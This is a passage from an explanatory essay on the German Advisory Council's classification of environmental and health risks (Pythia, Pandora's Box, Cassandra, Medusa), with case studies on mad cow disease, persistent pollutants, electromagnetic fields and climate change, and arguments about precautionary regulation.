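Part of the disagreement is about words. Baker and colleagues count a weak remnant as a continuing circulation, while Drijfhout and colleagues treat a very weak and shallow flow as a shutdown. They also look at different periods. But the 70 per cent is a share of model runs, not a probability, because, as the Council explained in 1998, adding more models does not remove an error if they all share it.

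The damage is clearer, though it depends on how warm the rest of the world becomes. René van Westen and Michiel Baatsen (2025), in *European Temperature Extremes Under Different AMOC Scenarios*, simulated an AMOC collapse in a world about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. London would have a cold spell of around −20 °C roughly once every ten years. Much stronger global warming would largely offset Europe's cooling.

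On this evidence, the collapse is still a Cyclops risk. After almost thirty years, the first strategy, research, has not established its probability, but it has shown that the danger rises with emissions, which is enough to act on. The Council had reached the same view with far less evidence. It criticised an economic model whose supposedly optimal path led to 6.2 °C of warming within 500 years, enough to make a collapse possible. It proposed limits of 2 °C in total and 0.2 °C per decade instead, deliberately tight because so much was unknown. Piers Forster and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, put the current rate of human-caused warming at 0.27 °C per decade.

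## Pythia and Pandora's Box: harm that cannot yet be measured

For Pythia and Pandora's Box risks, both the probability and the extent of damage are uncertain, whereas experts know roughly how much harm a Cyclops risk such as the collapse of the Atlantic circulation would do. Pandora's Box covers the cases in which any harm would be worldwide, irreversible and last for generations.

### Pythia

Pythia was the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. King Croesus of Lydia asked her whether he should attack Persia, and she answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and his own empire was destroyed. Croesus could tell from her answer that a great empire was at risk, but not which one.

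With a Pythia risk, regulators similarly have a plausible account of how serious harm could occur but no figure for its size. The Council's examples include a self-reinforcing greenhouse effect, the West Antarctic ice sheet and transgenic plants, whose risks experts dispute. Klinke and Renn call mad cow disease (BSE) the best example of the risk from biological and chemical agents whose effects are suspected but unmeasured.

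In Bundesregierung, the Council notes that Damocles and Cyclops risks mostly strike suddenly, while Pandora's Box, Cassandra and Medusa risks build up gradually during normal operation. Pythia risks can do either, so a regulator has to prepare for both an accident and a slow build-up.

### Pandora's Box

In the myth, Zeus created Pandora to take revenge for the theft of fire. Her box contained every evil and did no harm while it stayed shut. Once she opened it, the evils spread over the Earth and nobody could put them back.

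The Council's overview table lists only high persistency as the distinguishing feature of Pandora's Box, but in the text, Klinke and Renn require high persistency, high ubiquity and irreversibility together. The main examples are persistent organic pollutants, which are carbon-based chemicals that break down very slowly, travel with wind and water, and mostly build up in body fat. The class also includes lasting changes to ecosystems and substances that act on the hormone system. There may be no more than a reasoned suspicion that such a risk does any harm.

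### Where the border runs

Klinke and Renn originally distinguished the two classes by persistency, together with ubiquity and irreversibility. Their 2002 article in *Risk Analysis* added a test of the causal link. Scientists have established that the cause of a Pythia risk produces the harm, but not how much, whereas the causal link in Pandora's Box is only a credible assumption. Their 1999 paper had already suggested this distinction by rating Pythia risks as a matter of "uncertainty" and Pandora risks as one of "ignorance".

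The two tests can give different answers, and the Council's own examples show this in both directions.

- *The West Antarctic ice sheet.* Physicists understand how warm sea water melts the floating ice that holds back the glaciers. They cannot say how much ice will go or how fast. The causal test therefore puts this risk under Pythia, where the Council has it. But a collapse would raise the sea on every coast by several metres, and the ice would need thousands of years to grow back. By the persistency test it belongs in Pandora's Box.
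- *Bisphenol A.* This ingredient of hard plastics and can linings imitates the hormone oestrogen. In 1998, harm from the small doses in food was only a credible assumption. The causal test puts it in Pandora's Box, with the other hormone-like substances. Yet the body excretes it within about a day and it breaks down fairly quickly in rivers, so it fails the persistency test.

The persistency test is more useful because it shows whether a mistake could be reversed. The European Union has since banned most uses of bisphenol A in food packaging, and exposure from that source falls soon after the packaging leaves the shops, whereas no authority can restore a lost ice sheet. The causal test describes the state of research, which may change with the next experiment. Klinke and Renn did not always follow it either, since in 1999 they placed substances with only suspected effects under Pythia.

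### Strategies for Pythia

The Council ranks the strategies as follows:

1. *Take precautions and limit the effects.* The instruments are emission rules, limits on where people may use the risk source, compensation funds, international agreements on monitoring, and technical safeguards.
2. *Improve knowledge* of both the probability and the damage, through basic research and an international early warning system.
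3. *Manage the damage*, for instance with local limits on use and international teams for decontamination.

An authority starts with research on a Cyclops risk because it knows the maximum possible damage while it waits for results. It does not know the maximum damage from a Pythia risk, so it has to limit the possible damage before it starts to investigate.

The best-known emission rule is "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which comes from radiation protection. An operator whose emissions are already below the legal limit must reduce them further as long as the effort is reasonable. The Council defines reasonable effort in economic terms, as the level at which the cost of reducing the risk plus the cost of the remaining harm is lowest.

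Suppose a plant emits 100 units of a substance and can install up to three filters, each more expensive and less effective than the last. The table shows the total cost in millions of euros under three assumptions about the damage each unit does.

| Filters | Units still emitted | Cost of filters | Total if a unit does 0.1 million of damage | Total if it does 1 million | Total if it does 10 million |
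|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| one | 40 | 2 | **6** | 42 | 402 |
| two | 15 | 7 | 8.5 | **22** | 157 |
| three | 5 | 27 | 27.5 | 32 | **77** |

Whether one, two or three filters is the right number depends on the damage per unit, which nobody knows for a Pythia risk. Taken literally, the Council's formula therefore cannot be used for the class it was meant for. In practice, regulators ask what a well-run plant of the same kind can achieve. The Council also recommends such a rule, "best available control technology" (BACT), which needs no estimate of the damage. *The precautionary principle* (Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, 2004) is more open about the cost, and argues that possible irreversible harm justifies protection beyond the point at which costs and benefits balance.

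### Containment and funds

Containment means allowing a risky activity only in a small area or for a short time. If farmers plant a new crop on ten fields and it does not spread, it can ruin at most those ten fields. Containment therefore limits the damage even when nobody knows how large it could be.

The proviso matters most for things that reproduce. The Council gives the example of a virus that Australian authorities tested against rabbits on an island off the south coast. The virus escaped in 1995 despite extensive precautions, and within a year it had reached all the areas where rabbits live. Native animals came to no harm, but nobody could have recalled the virus if they had.

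Similarly, a time limit helps only if the harm appears before the licence expires. The human form of BSE typically takes a decade or more to appear, so a five-year trial of contaminated beef would have ended with no recorded cases.

The Council also favors strict liability, but doubts that courts can always enforce it for Pythia risks. A victim usually has to show who caused the harm and how, which is hard when scientists cannot show it either. The damage may also exceed the company's assets. The Council therefore recommends environmental liability funds. In a typical fund, everyone who profits from a risky activity pays in beforehand, and victims receive compensation without having to identify who caused the harm.

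Funds are also useful where liability is capped. If no insurer will cover an activity, strict liability may end it. A government that wants the activity to continue then has to cap the liability, and somebody else must pay for the harm above the cap.

Unless contributions depend on risk, a careful company pays as much into a compensation fund as a careless one, so it has less incentive to be careful. The incentive is weaker still when taxpayers provide the money, as happened with the human form of BSE. Families could not identify the meal or producer responsible, so in 2001 the British government set up a trust that compensated them without proof of fault.

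### Strategies for Pandora's Box

The order for Pandora's Box is different:

1. *Provide substitutes*, through research and subsidies for alternatives with the same benefit.
2. *Limit quantity and spread*, up to a ban. A government can set environmental standards, issue a limited number of tradable permits, or require better technology for holding the substance back.
3. *Manage the damage*, with trained staff, protective equipment and relief funds.

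The last item can achieve very little here. An emergency team can clean up a spill but cannot collect a pesticide from the Arctic Ocean. The harm depends almost entirely on how much of the substance people release, and they will release less if they have a substitute. A ban without a substitute tends to produce long lists of exemptions or smuggling.

The government's summary of the report also mentions diversity. If farmers use ten pesticides and one proves harmful, it does less damage than if every farmer had relied on it.

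The Council's diagram of how risks move between classes includes a warning that substitution may create a new risk, as happened with refrigerants. In the 1930s, chlorofluorocarbons replaced gases that were poisonous or flammable, but they turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Their successors, the hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. A newer refrigerant for car air conditioning breaks down within weeks, but almost all of it turns into trifluoroacetic acid, which hardly breaks down and reaches drinking water through rain. In 2025 Germany proposed that the European Union classify this acid as toxic to reproduction. Regulators should therefore apply the persistency test to both a substance and what it turns into.

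### The argument for precaution

For both classes the Council wants governments to act before they have proof. The reasoning behind this has five steps:

1. An authority does not normally regulate on weak evidence. Some study or other will cast suspicion on almost anything, and restrictions are expensive.
2. This is a sensible rule because the authority can correct a mistake. If the harm proves real, it withdraws the product and the harm stops.
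3. When harm is irreversible and worldwide, nobody can correct it after finding it.
4. At the time of the decision the severity of the harm is unknown, but chemists can already measure how long a substance lasts and how far it travels.
5. Persistency, ubiquity and irreversibility may therefore stand in for severity. A substance that scores high on them deserves regulation on weaker evidence than others.

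A simple calculation shows how much persistency matters. Industry releases 1,000 tonnes a year of each of two substances, one with a half-life of five days and the other with a half-life of ten years. After twenty years, doctors discover that both are harmful, and governments ban them.

| | Short-lived substance | Long-lived substance |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment on the day of the ban | 20 tonnes | 10,800 tonnes |
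| One month later | 0.3 tonnes | 10,800 tonnes |
| Twenty years later | nothing | 2,700 tonnes |

The evidence against the two substances was equally weak at the start, but the mistake is far more expensive for the long-lived one.

When a substance is everywhere, its harm is also hard to measure because epidemiologists have no unexposed people to compare with exposed ones. In the late 1990s the American company 3M looked for human blood free of its fluorinated chemicals. It found none in current blood supplies and had to turn to samples from soldiers who had enlisted around the time of the Korean War.

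The final step is still the weakest. Argon is persistent, it is in every breath of air, and no government could remove it, but it is harmless. Persistency and ubiquity multiply whatever harm a substance does, so they add none to a harmless one. The Council's definition of the intermediate area addresses this by requiring a reasoned suspicion that the source causes harm. Without that condition, the argument would apply to every durable material.

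Such properties can also be known while the effects of a substance are still unknown, and Renn and colleagues recommend them as a guide for an early warning system in that situation.

### Harmless innovations and forgone benefits

The obvious objection to restricting substances on suspicion is that most suspicions turn out to be wrong. If one in twenty suspected substances is dangerous, a government that restricts all twenty restricts nineteen harmless ones. It will also never learn what it has lost, because nobody counts the patients a restricted medicine would have cured. The objection is particularly strong for Pandora's Box, since a substance is often useful because it is durable. Electrical engineers chose polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) for transformers because the compounds hardly burn and do not decay.

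Klinke, Renn and the Council have several replies. Most risks never reach these classes, because the Council sorts them into the normal area first and wants fewer rules there. The measures are also graded, so a suspect substance may face only limits on where people can use it. Renn and colleagues say the authority should consider the benefits of a substance and its alternatives, and relax a ban if the benefits are overwhelming. Where the figures are too uncertain for a calculation, they would ask the affected groups how much extra safety they are willing to pay for.

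That last proposal is fair to the groups that take part. But companies that do not exist yet and the future users of their products cannot take part, so the forgone benefits are likely to get too little weight.

Renn and colleagues also tried to show that precaution can be selective by building two filters for chemicals. The "Pandora" filter combines how long a molecule lasts with how far it travels. The second combines its lifetime with its tendency to move from water into fat, which indicates whether it builds up in animals. Each property gets a grade of low, medium or high, and a filter stops a substance if one grade is high and the other at least medium. For the Pandora filter, "high" means a half-life above 50 days or a range above 8,600 kilometres.

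Seventy-nine substances went through both filters. Treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and persistent pollutants already covered 44 of them, and the filters stopped all 44. The other 35 were the organic chemicals that American industry produces in the largest quantities. The filters passed 30 of these and marked five for a closer look.

This is limited evidence of the filters' accuracy, because an algorithm chose the thresholds to separate these same 79 substances. A proper test would use other substances. Even then, finding no false alarms among 35 harmless substances would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 8 per cent. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances in the European Union, so that rate could mean well over a thousand false alarms. The filters do answer the crude objection that a rule based on persistency must stop everything new, since most ordinary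 chemicals are far from its limits.

The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, defends precaution by citing asbestos and similar cases. It argues that the economic damage from delay far exceeds the profits that manufacturers made before the ban. This comparison leaves out the benefits to the products' users. It also includes only cases in which the early warning was right, but judging a policy of acting on warnings would require counting false alarms too.

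### Mad cow disease

Vets identified BSE in British cattle in 1986. In 1988 the government banned the feed that spread it, which contained cattle and sheep remains. Nobody knew whether people could catch the disease. In early 1989 an official working party called human infection most unlikely, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Later that year the government banned brain, spinal cord and other risky organs from human food. In March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably given ten people a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which destroys the brain and is always fatal.

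The Council therefore wrote its report when the uncertainty was greatest. In 1997 the epidemiologist Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated that the total number of cases could be from 75 to 80,000. Three years later Azra Ghani and colleagues still could not rule out 136,000 cases.

The range was so wide because nobody knew the incubation period. Without it, the number of people already ill could not show how many eventually would be. Suppose ten people have fallen ill so far. If one in ten of those infected has already developed symptoms, there will be 100 cases in all. If the disease usually takes much longer to appear and only one in 10,000 has symptoms, there will be 100,000.

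In the end, vCJD killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, with deaths peaking at 28 in 2000. Only a few dozen people have died of it in other countries.

Comparing costs and benefits can't settle the matter when estimates range from 75 to 80,000 deaths. If a life is valued at £2 million, the loss is £150 million at the low end and £160 billion at the high end. The measures against BSE, which included the slaughter of millions of cattle, cost several billion pounds. In 1997, no one could say whether that was far more or far less than the measures were worth.

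The death toll seems to have stayed low mainly because the disease passes from cattle to people less easily than the pessimists feared, which the authorities could not know in 1989. The low toll therefore does not prove that precaution was unnecessary or that it saved tens of thousands of lives. But the case supports the Council's ranking, because the decisive evidence came more than six years after the ban on risky organs. A government that had put research first would have left those organs in the food supply until people began to die.

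The British government did not follow the strategy well. The public inquiry later found that slaughterhouses had often been careless about removing the organs. Ministers had also kept assuring people that beef was safe, so the 1996 announcement destroyed much of the public's trust.

In 2013 researchers reported finding the abnormal protein that marks the disease in 16 of about 32,000 stored appendices, or about 1 in 2,000. This rate suggested that there were tens of thousands of silent carriers. A later survey also found the protein in a few appendices removed before the epidemic, so it may not always come from BSE. A second wave of deaths has become less likely with each year that passes without one.

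### Persistent organic pollutants

Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants in 2001, and it came into force in 2004. It first covered twelve substances or groups of substances, including DDT, PCBs and dioxins. Parties must stop making and using most of the listed chemicals, restrict a few others, and reduce those that form as unwanted by-products.

The procedure for adding a chemical resembles the argument for precaution. A committee of experts first checks four things:

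- Persistence: a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil, or other evidence that the substance lasts.
- Build-up in living things: for example, a concentration in fish more than 5,000 times that in the water.
- Long-range transport: for example, a half-life in air of more than two days.
- Harm: evidence of damage to health or the environment, or data showing that damage is possible.

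Only the last of these is about harm, and it does not require proof. The committee then prepares a full risk profile and examines substitutes and costs before the member states decide. Lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to stop the procedure.

The convention's thresholds for persistence are much lower than the Council's. If a substance has a half-life of six months, about a thousandth of it is left after five years, and the Council rates harm that lasts five years as "rather low" in persistency. Some chemicals that qualify for the convention would therefore not belong in Pandora's Box. The lower thresholds make sense because industry keeps releasing these substances, which can keep them at harmful levels for as long as the releases continue.

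The list has roughly tripled since 2001. In 2023 the parties added the pesticide methoxychlor, the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus, and UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. UV-328 was a harder case than most, partly because it travels long distances inside plastic waste. In 2025 they added the insecticide chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, and a group of long-chain fluorinated acids.

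Chlorinated paraffins, which are added to plastics and metalworking fluids, show why the choice of substitute matters. The convention listed the short-chain version in 2017, but manufacturers used the medium-chain version as a replacement, and the convention took another eight years to list that. Governments could avoid such delays by assessing closely related chemicals as a group, as they did with the fluorinated acids.

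The Stockholm Convention bans DDT in farming but lets countries spray it inside houses against the mosquitoes that carry malaria if they have no safe, effective and affordable alternative. This exception keeps DDT's most beneficial use and releases far less of it into the environment than spraying fields did.

PCBs are the best evidence for the third step of the argument, that some kinds of harm cannot be corrected after they are found. Industrial production began in 1929. The Swedish chemist Sören Jensen discovered PCBs in wildlife in 1966, and most industrial countries had stopped making them by the 1980s. Yet in 2018 Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues calculated that PCBs still threatened the long-term survival of more than half the world's killer whale populations.

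The Council rated the damage from persistent pollutants as "conjecture only". This fits the original twelve badly, because by 1998 biologists had known for decades that DDT thins the eggshells of birds of prey. The rating suits newer substances such as trifluoroacetic acid, which are already widespread while toxicologists still disagree about their effects.

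## Cassandra and Medusa: when public concern and expert assessment diverge

The first four classes differ mainly in what experts know about a danger, but Cassandra and Medusa depend just as much on how the public reacts to it. Experts consider a Cassandra risk probable and serious, but the public largely ignores it. People are very afraid of a Medusa risk, although experts consider it small. Both classes imply that the public is wrong, so an authority can use them only if it is confident that the experts are right.

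| | Little public concern | Great public concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts rate the risk high** | Cassandra, if the damage is far in the future | no gap: politics and science have the same priorities |
| **Experts rate the risk low** | normal area | Medusa |

### Cassandra

Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the gift of prophecy. When she rejected him, he cursed her so that nobody would ever believe her. She foresaw that the Greeks would take Troy, but the Trojans ignored her.

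A Cassandra risk is probable and serious, but the damage comes only after a long delay. In Bundesregierung, the Council argues that authorities would intervene if the same damage were due soon. Its examples include gradual climate change and the slow damage that nitrogen and sulphur do to forests. Klinke and Renn add the loss of biological diversity.

People also underestimate some immediate dangers, such as accidents in their free time. The Council thinks better information can correct this. Information helps less when the harm is delayed, because people can understand a distant danger and still do nothing. They feel safe for now and can tell themselves that somebody will find a remedy before the damage arrives.

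That hope is sometimes justified, but it was not for asbestos. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, typically appears decades after a worker inhales the fibres, and doctors still cannot cure it. Germany banned asbestos in 1993, yet more than 1,000 people a year still die there of diseases it caused.

Elections make the problem worse. Suppose a government can spend 10 billion euros now to prevent 100 billion euros of damage in sixty years. With four-year terms, that government bears the whole cost and the fifteenth government after it gets the benefit.

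The Council ranks the strategies as follows:

1. *Strengthen long-term responsibility.* States, multinational companies and reinsurers should commit themselves publicly, for instance through codes of conduct. Long-term policies need institutions that outlast a government, and the people who will suffer the damage should have a say in them. Funds can set money aside for later harm.
2. *Reduce the risk continuously* through substitutes and limits on quantity, up to a ban. The instruments are largely those for Pandora's Box, with charges as an addition. "Joint implementation" lets one country pay for reductions in another and count them as its own.
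3. *Plan for contingencies.* This covers emergency protection and the restoration of damaged land.

Commitment comes before reduction because delayed damage usually builds up over decades, and a limit on emissions achieves little if the next government lifts it.

### Medusa

Medusa was one of the three Gorgon sisters, and anyone who looked at her turned to stone. In the Medusa class, the probability and extent of damage are rather low, but many people are exposed and the mobilisation potential is high. The standard example is the fear that weak electromagnetic fields cause cancer.

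Medusa risks have their own class because public resistance to them can push a government into bad decisions, even though their physical danger would hardly call for special care. According to Klinke and Renn, regulators who have been through many such disputes may prefer banning a harmless activity to defending it.

The strategies are, in order:

1. *Build confidence.* Independent institutions should report openly on what research has found and on how hypothetical many of the fears are. The people affected should take part in licensing.
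2. *Improve knowledge* through research that makes the estimates more reliable.
3. *Communicate about the risk.*

Medusa is the only class without emergency management, since nobody expects an emergency.

The third strategy changed within a year. In 1998 the Council wanted clear explanations of cause and effect, more environmental education, and measurements that go directly to the public. In nearly all of these, information passes from experts to citizens. In 1999 Klinke and Renn instead listed two-way communication, citizen involvement and informed consent.

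Citizens who participate also have a duty to set priorities. The Council wants them to choose between options that each have risks, rather than vote against the one they fear. For example, if a village refuses a phone mast, its residents are less exposed to the mast but more exposed to their own phones, which they hold against their heads. The phones have to transmit at higher power to reach a mast further away.

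Precautionary measures can worry people instead of reassuring them. In experiments published in 2005 by the psychologists Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz, participants who were told about precautionary measures against mobile phone radiation tended to become more worried. A government that lowers a limit "just in case" may therefore convince people that there was something to fear. Such measures need careful explanation, but the worry they may cause is a poor reason to withhold one that the evidence supports.

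### How sure are the experts?

The texts disagree about how certain the probabilities are. The Council's table rates certainty about the probability as "rather low" for both classes, but a few pages later the Council writes that hardly any uncertainty remains about Cassandra risks. In 1999 Klinke and Renn grouped Cassandra and Medusa with Sword of Damocles as risks whose probabilities are known. Their 2002 article in *Risk Analysis* also calls the probability well known. They also moved Medusa on the diagram from the border of the normal area, where the Council had placed it, to inside that area.

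For Cassandra, the difference mostly affects how one judges the public. People who do nothing are repressing an unpleasant fact if the probability is well known, but some of them have a respectable reason to hesitate if certainty is rather low. In the 1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C in the long run, and the lower figure is much less alarming than the upper one. By 2021 the likely range had narrowed to 2.5 to 4 °C, which largely removed this reason to hesitate.

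The accuracy of the expert rating matters much more for Medusa, because placing a risk in this class assumes that the experts are right. These risks involve so many people that a small error in the estimated risk to each person adds up to a large error in the total.

Suppose a tumour occurs in 6 in 100,000 people a year and a new technology raises that rate by a tenth. Researchers who follow 250,000 users for ten years would expect 165 cases instead of 150. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 12 in either direction, so the study has only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant increase. A non-significant result would therefore not show that the technology has no effect, and if a billion people used it, it would cause 6,000 extra tumours a year.

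The Council wrote that any effects of electromagnetic fields remain below the threshold of statistical significance but cannot be ruled out, and it called their probability partly uncertain. Its table therefore represents this example more accurately than the later papers do.

The rating also affects the order of the strategies. If the probability is well known, there is little left to research, and the second strategy is mainly symbolic. If certainty is rather low, research ought to come before reassurance, or at least alongside it, so that an authority does not ask people to trust an answer it does not yet have.

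The evidence on low doses of ionising radiation, such as X-rays, has changed since 1998. The German government's summary (Bundesregierung) names them as another Medusa example because no statistics could demonstrate that they cause cancer. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues published a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. The rate of death from solid cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray, the unit of absorbed dose. The average worker had received about 0.02 gray, which corresponds to an increase of roughly 1 per cent. The experts of 1998 were right that the danger to each person was small, but it became measurable once a study was large enough.

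### The objection to the label

Critics can object that the Medusa label treats public concern as a mistake before anyone has examined it. The government's summary defines the class by dangers that the public considers far greater than they really are. Whoever decides how great they "really are" therefore settles the dispute in advance, and the only question left is how to persuade the public.

The Medusa label would be very useful to a company that profits from the risk. In 1993, just after the US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that passive smoking causes lung cancer, the tobacco company Philip Morris helped to set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The coalition claimed to defend good research and attacked the evidence against passive smoking as "junk science". Its campaign made passive smoking look like a Medusa risk despite the evidence that it was harmful.

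A defender of the class can rightly answer that this was a plain abuse, since independent experts sided with the concerned public. But this defence relies on having independent experts. With a new technology, the people who understand it best often work for its manufacturers, and outsiders may depend on the manufacturers' data.

Honest experts can also be wrong. The Council itself reports that experts often overrate how certain their statements are, do not like to admit gaps in their knowledge, and tend to rate Pythia and Pandora's Box risks too low. This is a problem for the Medusa class, because a Pythia risk that experts underrate and the public fears looks the same as a Medusa risk.

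British ministers made this mistake with mad cow disease. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe. Such reassurance is a way to handle a Medusa risk, and this was a poor example of it because the public could only watch.

The label does not fit the myth either. In the myth, Medusa did kill, so people were right to fear her, and her head still turned people to stone after Perseus had cut it off. The Council compares unfounded fears with the fear of the Gorgons, who never existed, but Apollo's curse never existed either, and the Council takes the stories behind the other five classes as they stand. Klinke and Renn point out that Medusa was the only mortal Gorgon and conclude that argument, research and communication can defeat a Medusa risk, although Perseus killed her with a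 sword.

### What the Council can say in reply

The scheme contains three answers to the objection, and none of them is complete.

The people affected take part in decisions. The Council says that informing the public is not enough and that people must decide for themselves how much weight to give their fears. The value of participation depends on whether people can change the outcome, and not just details such as the colour of the mast.

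The second answer is research, which can prove the label wrong. A classification that a new study can overturn is less offensive than a final verdict. For that to work, an authority should state in advance which findings would lead it to change the classification, and critics should help design the studies, but the Council asks for neither.

One reply is that mobilisation counts as a criterion in its own right. Fear and conflict do harm even when what people fear is harmless, and a regulator who considers only the physical hazard will miss that harm. In an experiment that Michael Witthöft and James Rubin published in 2013, 147 volunteers sat through fifteen minutes of what they believed was a Wi-Fi signal, though there was none. Some had first watched a television report about the dangers of Wi-Fi. More than half of the volunteers reported symptoms that they attributed to the signal, and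 the report made symptoms more likely among anxious participants. In spring 2020, arsonists attacked dozens of British phone masts after rumours linked the 5G mobile network to covid-19.

If protest is enough to put a risk in the intermediate area, well-organised groups can get special care for a small danger while a larger one goes unnoticed. Classifying a risk this way also leaves open whether the fear is justified, so an authority can take people's distress seriously and still be wrong about its cause.

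Public distrust may also be justified. In 1998 it emerged that some containers for spent nuclear fuel, including the "Castor" containers used in Germany, had exceeded the limits for surface contamination, and that the nuclear industry had known of the problem for years. Klinke and Renn consider the danger to health low but the loss of credibility large. The protesters may have overestimated the radiation, but their distrust of the operators was largely justified. Klinke and Renn therefore want measures that make operators obey the law as well as measures that build public confidence.

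### Electromagnetic fields

The Council's example, electromagnetic fields, includes both the very low-frequency fields from power lines and household wiring and the radio waves used by mobile phones and their masts. X-rays cause cancer by breaking chemical bonds in DNA, but neither of these has enough energy to do that. Strong radio waves heat tissue, and exposure limits protect people against that, but the dispute is about weaker fields.

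In 1998 the Council wrote that most of the serious studies of electromagnetic fields found some biological effects but no danger. It attributed a slightly raised cancer rate near American power lines to differences in income. Houses beside pylons are cheap, so poorer families live in them, and poverty is linked to certain cancers. The Council reported that the effect disappeared once researchers compared people with the same income.

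In 2000 Anders Ahlbom and colleagues combined nine studies of childhood leukaemia. Children whose homes had average magnetic fields of 0.4 microtesla or more had about twice the usual risk, and adjusting for social status made little difference. Fewer than 1 per cent of the children lived in such homes. In 2001 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified these fields as "possibly carcinogenic". The WHO later estimated that, if the fields did cause leukaemia, they would account for 100 to 2,400 of the roughly 49,000 childhood cases a year worldwide. In 2022 Aryana Amoon and colleagues combined more recent studies and found no increase in risk. Nobody has fully explained why the earlier association faded.

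IARC put radio waves in the same group, "possibly carcinogenic", in 2011. The evidence in humans was "limited", meaning that some studies had found an association that might be causal, but the experts could not rule out chance, bias or other causes. The classification is based on how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at all, not on how many cancers it causes at ordinary doses. The risk could therefore be very small, but the concern had some scientific basis.

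Much of the evidence came from Interphone, a study in 13 countries that asked patients with brain tumours and healthy people how much they had used their phones. The 10 per cent of users with the most call time had 40 per cent higher odds of a glioma, a type of brain tumour. But regular users as a whole had 19 per cent lower odds than other people. Hardly anyone believes that phones protect against brain tumours, so the comparison was probably flawed. People with a tumour may also remember their phone use differently from healthy people.

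The WHO then commissioned a set of systematic reviews, which appeared mainly in 2024 and 2025. Three of them matter most here:

- Ken Karipidis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 studies of cancer in humans. They concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain tumours. They found no increase even among people who had used phones for ten years or more.
- Meike Mevissen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 animal studies. They found evidence of high certainty that radio waves increased gliomas and a rare tumour of the heart in male rats.
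- Xavier Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues (2024) examined experiments on headaches and other symptoms. They found little or no effect, and volunteers could not tell better than chance whether the field was on, even if they considered themselves sensitive to it.

The first two reviews are hard to reconcile. The largest rat study, conducted in the United States, exposed the animals' whole bodies to radio waves for nine hours a day over two years. The highest dose was 75 times the whole-body limit for the public, and the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about phones. But an Italian study found more of the heart tumours at a dose close to the public limit, so high doses do not fully explain the tumours. Critics including Ronald Melnick, who led the design of the American study, argue that the WHO reviews do not demonstrate safety.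 In 2024, an advisory group recommended that IARC make reassessing radio waves a high priority.

The human evidence deserves more weight because it comes from people exposed to realistic doses. Brain tumour rates in the Nordic countries have also remained fairly stable since nearly everyone acquired a phone. A large effect would have shown up by now, but a small one could still go undetected, as the calculation above shows, and so could one that takes forty years to appear.

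Mobile phones therefore fit the Medusa profile better today than they did in 1998, when most people had used them for only a few years or not at all. The certainty has risen from "rather low" to moderate because researchers took the concern seriously enough to study it for twenty-five years. The authorities would still have no good answer to a sceptical citizen if they had relied on confidence-building alone.

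### Is climate change still a Cassandra risk?

In 1998, gradual climate change seemed to fit the Cassandra class perfectly. The Council expected severe damage in vulnerable places such as coasts and mountains, but far enough in the future for most people to ignore it.

Most people now take global warming, a Cassandra risk, seriously, but they think most of their compatriots do not. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Eighty-nine per cent wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight it. On average, respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give the same.

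The damage has also begun. By 2024, human activity had warmed the world by about 1.4 °C. Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) attributed 37 per cent of heat deaths in 43 countries between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused climate change. The Council does not count harm that is certain as a risk, so only further damage can still belong in the Cassandra class.

The formal profile of a Cassandra risk, however, requires only probability, damage and delay; the disbelief comes from the myth. The delay differs greatly between kinds of damage. Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2014 that a single emission of carbon dioxide causes the most warming about ten years later. Sea level responds far more slowly. Even if warming stops at 1.5 °C, the IPCC expects the oceans to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years. Sea level rise therefore remains a Cassandra risk regardless of how many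 people believe in it.

Belief has also changed less than one might have hoped. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1998, and in 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme expected current policies to lead to 2.8 °C of warming this century. Klinke and Renn call the Cassandra strategies "consciousness building", which suggests that people will act once they are aware of the danger. The Council's original wording, long-term responsibility, now fits the problem better, because a voter may be fully aware of climate change and still prefer that people in other countries or later decades pay for it.

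German climate law shows that commitment can produce results but is fragile. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law endangered the freedom of younger people by leaving too much of the effort until after 2030. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels. In 2024 it relaxed the law and dropped the binding yearly targets for individual sectors such as transport. The second strategy has a stronger record. The European Union has limited emissions from power stations and heavy industry with tradable permits since 2005, and these emissions have fallen by about half, though cheap wind and solar power also helped.

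Deaths from heat are harder to classify because they are probable and serious but have a delay of only about ten years. The Council put probable, serious risks without a long delay in the intolerable area and gave them no class of their own, because it assumed that nobody would knowingly permit them.

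## How a risk is assigned to a class and moves to another

Assessors classify a risk by answering a set of questions, and these questions leave deaths from heat without a class. In their 2002 article in *Risk Analysis*, Klinke and Renn arranged the questions as a decision tree, in which each answer leads to a result or another question. The Council had printed a shorter tree in 1998.

### The five questions of 2002

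In outline, the tree runs as follows:

1. *Does the risk exceed the threshold on any criterion?* If not, it is in the normal area and routine management is enough.
2. *Is the extent of damage known?* If not, the risk belongs in Pandora's Box when the harm would be persistent, ubiquitous and irreversible, and in Pythia otherwise.
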